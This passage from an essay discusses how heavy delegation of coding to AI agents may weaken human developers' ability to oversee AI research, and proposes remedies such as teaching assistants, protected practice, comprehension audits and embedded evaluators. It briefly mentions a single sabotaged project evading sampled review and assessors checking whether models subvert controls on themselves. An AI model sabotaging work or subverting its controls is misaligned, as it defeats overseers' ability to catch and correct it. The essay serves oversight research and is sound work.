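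Experts can catch common mistakes without reviewing every project. If 5% of projects share a careless mistake, a random sample of 100 will almost certainly include a few of them, and the company can then correct the cause. Sampling works much less well against a single act of sabotage. If experts check a fifth of the projects at random, they have a one in five chance of picking the sabotaged one, and they still have to recognize the sabotage.

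A small group is also hard to hold to account. Chan and colleagues warn that automation could leave decisions about dangerous capabilities to a handful of people with few checks on them. If only five people at a company understand how it trains its models, neither the board nor the other staff can tell whether those five are right. If one of the five resigned, the company would also lose whatever only that person knew.

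### The link nobody has tested

Some steps of the argument have much better evidence than others. Companies have measured the growth in AI-written code. Researchers have measured how AI use affects learning in short experiments, including the gap in debugging that Shen and Tamkin found, but nobody has shown that months of delegation make experienced AI developers worse at finding faults. Two expert reviews suggest what kind of skill reviewers of AI research need, but that is very little evidence. Reviewers on open-source projects comment less on each line than they used to, but this doesn't show that they have become less able to review code.

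No study has shown that reviewers who lost skill by delegating work to AI miss more faults in AI-written research. An AI company could test much of this without taking away anyone's AI tools for long. It could first measure how well its reviewers find faults without AI. It could then give them all the same AI-written experiments with planted faults, and randomly vary how much time they get and whether an AI reviewer helps them.

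If more skilled reviewers caught more faults even with an AI reviewer's help, losing skill would threaten oversight. If extra time made a large difference and skill made almost none, the company would do better to slow its agents down than to have its engineers code by hand again. The test would not show why some reviewers were less skilled than others, so the company would have to repeat it with the same people a year later to see whether delegating work to AI had weakened their skills.

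## Ways to keep developers competent

A company can act before the results of such a test are in, because several ways of maintaining skills take only a few hours a month. Developers can adopt some of them alone, while others need a toolmaker, an employer or a regulator. Most are based on inferences from the studies above, not on trials with working developers.

### What developers can do alone

The simplest advice is to keep writing some code by hand, as Cassidy Williams of GitHub recommends in IT Brew's *How to prevent skill atrophy in the age of AI-assisted coding*. Many developers may already do this. According to the article, 59% of the 30,903 developers in Stack Overflow's 2026 survey intentionally avoid AI at work or school, and losing job skills was a top reason (17%). The 59% presumably includes people who avoid AI only for certain tasks, so we can't tell how much practice they get.

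It matters which work developers keep doing themselves. The airline pilots who had supervised a computer for years could still fly by hand but made many navigation mistakes. By analogy, an engineer probably gains little from typing out routine loops and more from working out why a run failed before showing it to an agent.

In *Agentic Skill Decay*, Osmani (2026) advises newcomers to form a hypothesis before they prompt an agent and to predict what might fail in the code it returns. In the training-recipe example, the researcher could write down "a gain of one to three points" before asking an agent to run the comparison. If the score falls instead, the researcher has a specific belief to correct, and people usually learn well from corrected errors. Researchers can also use these notes to check their research judgement. A researcher who was 80% sure of each of fifty predictions but got only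 thirty right is overconfident. Writing down a prediction takes a few minutes per experiment, but busy people will be tempted to skip it.

Ed Frederici, chief technology officer of the software company Appfire, tells IT Brew that developers should give an "oral defense" of AI code they accept. Explaining code to a colleague can reveal gaps in understanding that a quick read would miss, but a colleague who hasn't read the code can't tell whether a confident explanation is correct. In Shen and Tamkin's experiment, the AI users who asked for explanations scored well, but they had chosen to work that way, so the explanations may not be the reason for their scores.

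Frederici also suggests watching each developer's defect rate for signs that their skills are declining. But that rate, like bug counts in code review, also changes whenever the agents change.

### Assistants that teach

Toolmakers could make learning the default instead of relying on developers' willpower, for example by building an assistant that withholds finished code. Balepur and colleagues in effect tested this with their limited chatbot. Its users understood their programs better than the agent users did but worked more slowly. The agent users still preferred the agent, so a toolmaker that withheld code would probably lose customers.

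An assistant can also require the user to think before using its code. Mehra and colleagues cite tools that reveal code only after the user has engaged with the problem, and others with a "teach-back" gate, which makes the user explain the code before accepting it. They object that these tools interrupt every interaction. An engineer who supervises dozens of agents would soon answer the prompts without thinking. Claude Code has an optional learning mode that leaves small pieces of code for the user to write, but none of the programming experiments described earlier tested it.

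In July 2026, Mehra and colleagues proposed SHIELD, which runs beside a coding agent and teaches only when it detects a gap in the developer's knowledge. The agent has to record each change it makes, its reasons, the alternatives it considered and its confidence. SHIELD identifies the concepts involved and compares them with a map of what the developer already seems to know. If a concept seems unfamiliar to the developer and useful in other work, SHIELD queues a question that the developer can answer at any time. A weak answer leads to a short lesson and another question, and SHIELD updates the map.

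In an example of how SHIELD works, a developer asks an agent to fix a payment program that resends failed messages at fixed intervals. The agent makes the program wait longer after each failure and adds a random delay, so that many senders don't all retry at once. SHIELD then asks the developer to explain the key idea behind the change and, because the answer shows only partial understanding, offers a lesson.

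The prototype works with Claude Code. Mehra and colleagues report promising feedback from inside their company, Accenture, but have not published a user study. SHIELD may also miss skill decay, because it draws its first map from code the developer wrote by hand and treats everything in that code as still familiar. A developer who wrote the code three years ago and has delegated ever since would get few questions about it. The people who delegate most may also be the least likely to open the optional queue.

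### Practice that employers protect

Employers can reserve working time for practice, which toolmakers and developers with deadlines cannot do. For junior developers, this would mean fixing some of the small bugs that senior engineers now give to agents, and discussing the fixes with an experienced colleague.

The earlier model, which uses invented numbers, suggests concentrating this practice at the start of a career. A beginner who does all the work by hand reaches the reviewing standard of 0.3 in about 3.6 years. One who does half by hand takes about 9.2 years. That includes 4.6 years of hand work, a year more than the first beginner needs, because more of the skill fades along the way. After reaching the standard, either can stay there by doing 30% of the work by hand. The model ignores what juniors learn from agents, so it overstates how much hand work they need.

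This training is expensive. A junior working by hand produces much less than one using agents, and also takes up a senior's time. The junior may then leave for a rival that paid for none of the training, so each company has a reason to let others do it.

Aviation is a useful model for keeping experienced staff competent. In 2013 the US Federal Aviation Administration issued a non-binding safety alert encouraging airlines to have pilots fly by hand, both in training and on ordinary flights when the workload is low. An AI company could likewise have engineers repair low-stakes jobs without AI. It could also build the equivalent of a simulator from failed training runs, where engineers get the logs and the code and have to find the fault themselves.

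Half a day of this practice each month would take about 2.5% of an engineer's working time. The company would also learn how long its engineers take to find faults unaided and whether that changes from year to year. The pilot studies give some reason to think recent practice would help, though rehearsing the same few failures might not. The faults would therefore need to be varied and fairly recent, and someone skilled would have to prepare them.

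A company could decide what its developers should practice by studying the defects its reviewers missed. Chan and colleagues propose "oversight effectiveness retrospectives", which record who or what reviewed each defect, how serious it was and how long it took to find. They expect this to take more effort than any other oversight measure they recommend to companies.

### How a comprehension audit works

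An engineer who is good at repairing old runs may still know nothing about code an AI agent merged recently. In October 2026, Bodkin and colleagues proposed comprehension audits to address this gap. The people responsible for a piece of AI development would have to explain it to independent examiners without AI help, and if they couldn't, work that depends on it would stop. Bodkin and colleagues know of no published scheme for leading AI companies that requires passing such a test before development continues.

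The audit covers a "contribution", such as a completed experiment, a new dataset or a change to a training recipe. A contribution may consist of hundreds of small code changes across many pull requests, or hundreds of agent runs. Whoever directed the work and accepted the results is responsible for all of it, however much AI did.

Auditors work inside the company for an extended period and follow its projects. They choose some contributions because they are important or new, and others because of warning signs, such as a team that merges three times as much code while its reviewers comment less. They pick some at random to follow trends across the company. The team doesn't know about the audit while the auditors read its code, specifications, results and records of decisions. The auditors may drop a low-risk contribution if they give a written reason, unless it was chosen at random. Then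 they call a meeting at short notice. If it doesn't take place in time, the contribution goes on hold.

The meeting lasts up to about ninety minutes and resembles the oral defense of a thesis. The company proposes who attends, and the auditors can require other contributors to come. Attendees may use AI to find and display files, but not to analyze them or answer questions. They must say when an answer depends on something they learned after the work was finished. No single person has to know everything, but someone responsible for each important aspect must be able to answer questions about it. How much that person has to know depends on the topic.

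| Required understanding | Topics |
|---|---|
| Deep | Architecture and design; how the code behaves; how and why the team made its decisions |
| Familiarity | Main findings; analysis of the results |
| Limited | The inner workings of the trained model; root causes of its behavior |

The last row asks for little because nobody in the industry can fully explain why a trained model behaves as it does.

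The auditors can give a pass, a conditional pass or a fail. They give a conditional pass for gaps in less critical parts, including gaps left by a colleague who has quit, and set a deadline for closing them. One critical gap, or a pattern of smaller ones in an important area, is enough to fail.

After a failure, the contributors stop developing the work, and the company may not release any system that depends on it, even for internal use. An executive is responsible for fixing the problem, and the auditors check the fix before lifting the restrictions. If a unit fails repeatedly or on a critical system, it loses permission to release anything. The company must also withdraw the affected releases and add safeguards.

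The contributors or their managers can appeal to a review board, which could be a regulator, an accrediting body or an internal oversight team. The restrictions stay in force during the appeal. The board relies mainly on the record of the first meeting, so the team can't use the appeal to gain time to study. A failure is not supposed to affect anyone's performance review.

### Auditing a training recipe

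Suppose the auditors choose the change that raised worked solutions to a tenth of the training text. The researcher explains why the idea seemed promising and which texts the team removed to make room. An auditor asks whether that means a tenth of the documents or a tenth of the words. The engineer says it means words and finds the line of code that counts them.

The auditor then asks what happens when a run restarts. The engineer says the model continues with the next unread text, but when asked to show this, finds that the agent's code goes back to the beginning of the text. Nobody in the room knows how many runs restarted. The team answered the design questions well but fails on how the code behaves. The company can't use models trained on the new mix until the team finds the affected runs, corrects the code and shows that it understands the correction.

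This example closely follows one of two fictional cases that Bodkin and colleagues use. In their case, a team says its software excludes unfinished experiments from a ranking, but the code fills in the missing scores with the median of the completed ones. An experiment that stopped early could therefore rank first.

The two-point gain would cause the team much less trouble. In the other fictional case, an engineer sees a six-point swing on a test, reruns it with a different random seed and keeps only the second result. He can't justify leaving out the first, and Bodkin and colleagues call his analysis flawed. He still passes, with recommendations, because he knows what he did and which causes were possible. A researcher who trusted the two-point gain too readily would probably also pass with recommendations.

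Comprehension audits are therefore strict about code and system design but lenient about research judgement. The experts who rejected two AI-written papers relied most on that skill. Bodkin and colleagues defend the leniency because they want a failure to mean only that people don't understand their work, and because they think teams will be more honest if they can admit a scientific mistake without failing. That is reasonable, but a company would need another check on whether its researchers draw the right conclusions.

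### Whether the audits would work

No company has tried a comprehension audit, and Claude drafted both fictional cases, so the evidence on how well such audits would work is indirect.

Teams could try to cram for the audit. Short notice and follow-up questions make this harder, but an agent can explain a codebase to an engineer in an evening. An engineer who crams successfully at least understands the code by the time of the meeting, but too late to have caught a fault before approving it. To test whether auditors can detect cramming, a company could secretly include a few engineers who had not worked on a contribution but had spent one day studying it with an agent. If they passed as often as the real contributors, the audit would not be measuring what people knew when they approved the work.

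The audit also assumes that people who can explain a design are better at finding its faults. In Oertel's experiment, participants who thought they understood the code better found errors faster, but they were rating themselves on very short programs. The engineer in the training-recipe audit correctly described what the code was supposed to do, and the fault was discovered only because the auditor asked to see the code. Auditors could test the assumption by planting a fault in a copy of each contribution and giving the team half an hour to find it without AI. After a few dozen audits, they could compare the results with the grades.

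A modest number of audits can detect a widespread problem. If a share *f* of contributions would fail an audit, the chance that *n* random audits find at least one failure is 1 − (1 − *f*)ⁿ. When a quarter would fail, 17 audits give a 99% chance of finding one. When only 5% would fail, it takes 90 audits to reach the same chance, and most of the badly understood contributions would still go unexamined.

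Finding auditors may be difficult because they need expert knowledge of the field and enough independence to fail a company that may be paying them or granting them access. Bodkin and colleagues estimate that two full-time auditors could do 22 audits in a three-month pilot, with each audit taking about 45 hours of auditor time. At that rate, six auditors could do 66 a quarter if they had no other duties. Auditors may also disagree about what counts as adequate understanding, so the pilot would require them to grade separately and agree at least 90% of the time.

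The company's staff would spend only about 150 hours on the pilot. The halt is a bigger drawback. If a team failed on a training recipe shortly before a release, the halt might delay the new model for weeks while a rival released its own. Teams that wanted to be sure of passing would also have to merge only what they could understand, and so lose some of the speed they adopted agents to gain.

Bodkin and colleagues concede that competition may lead companies to weaken the audits, and they favor eventually making audits mandatory for everyone. Their pilot would not include binding halts, so it could show whether auditors agree and what an audit costs, but not whether a company would accept a delay. Companies might more readily accept halts that apply only to the code restricting what agents can do.

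A company could pass every audit and still have engineers who can't write the code themselves. The audits protect people's understanding of particular work, which matters more for oversight than coding skill does, but engineers still need practice to keep that skill.

### What the law and the companies' pledges cover

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires the makers of high-risk AI systems to design them so that the people overseeing them can understand the systems' abilities and limits. One such person is a recruiter who supervises software that ranks job applicants. The article doesn't require the engineers who built the software to understand the code that an agent wrote for them.

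The article does not apply yet either. The National Law Review reported in July 2026 that an amending law had moved the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as machinery.

Other industries certify people. Bodkin and colleagues cite the licensing of nuclear plant operators, who work with engineered systems based on well-understood principles. Examiners of AI developers would have fewer settled answers to grade against.

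In September 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI promised to let outside evaluators work inside their companies with access like an employee's. Bodkin and colleagues note that neither promise includes testing what staff understand, and the details published since don't add it.

Anthropic has gone further on access, giving six METR employees offices, company hardware and access to internal systems roughly equal to that of its own risk assessment teams, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. Anthropic can't veto their findings, though it can require narrow redactions. But they have no access to model architecture, which is among the first things auditors would ask about in a comprehension audit. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) describes the aim as closing the gap between evaluators' understanding of a company's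 systems and the company's own. Evaluators could close that gap completely and still know too little if the company's own staff no longer understood how the systems work.

The independence of another evaluator, Accenture, is also in doubt. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic will pay Accenture for its work and that the two companies already run a joint business group. A group of evaluators has argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators shouldn't have other significant business with the companies they assess.

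In November, OpenAI named Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce as its first four assessors. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* says they assess the alignment of its models, its safeguards and its monitoring systems. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) lists four questions for its team of six, all about whether models try to subvert the controls on themselves or their successors. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* covers six weeks of reviewing OpenAI's alignment tests and says the access is not comparable to an employee's.

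Assessors who can't speak freely with employees would struggle to judge what those employees understand. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, says that only two of the four assessors seem to be allowed to talk to employees and that none can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. If an employee OpenAI hasn't pre-approved contacts Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. OpenAI replies that assessors can ask to speak to more people and that it expects to deepen these relationships.

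Either company could add staff understanding to what its evaluators assess without setting up a new institution. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes that evaluators try to verify or disprove developers' specific safety claims. If a company claimed that its engineers understand the code they approve, an evaluator with access to the code and the engineers could test that claim with a comprehension audit. OpenAI and Transluce haven't settled the terms of the broader assessment they plan for early 2027, but its stated subject is again OpenAI's tests of its models.
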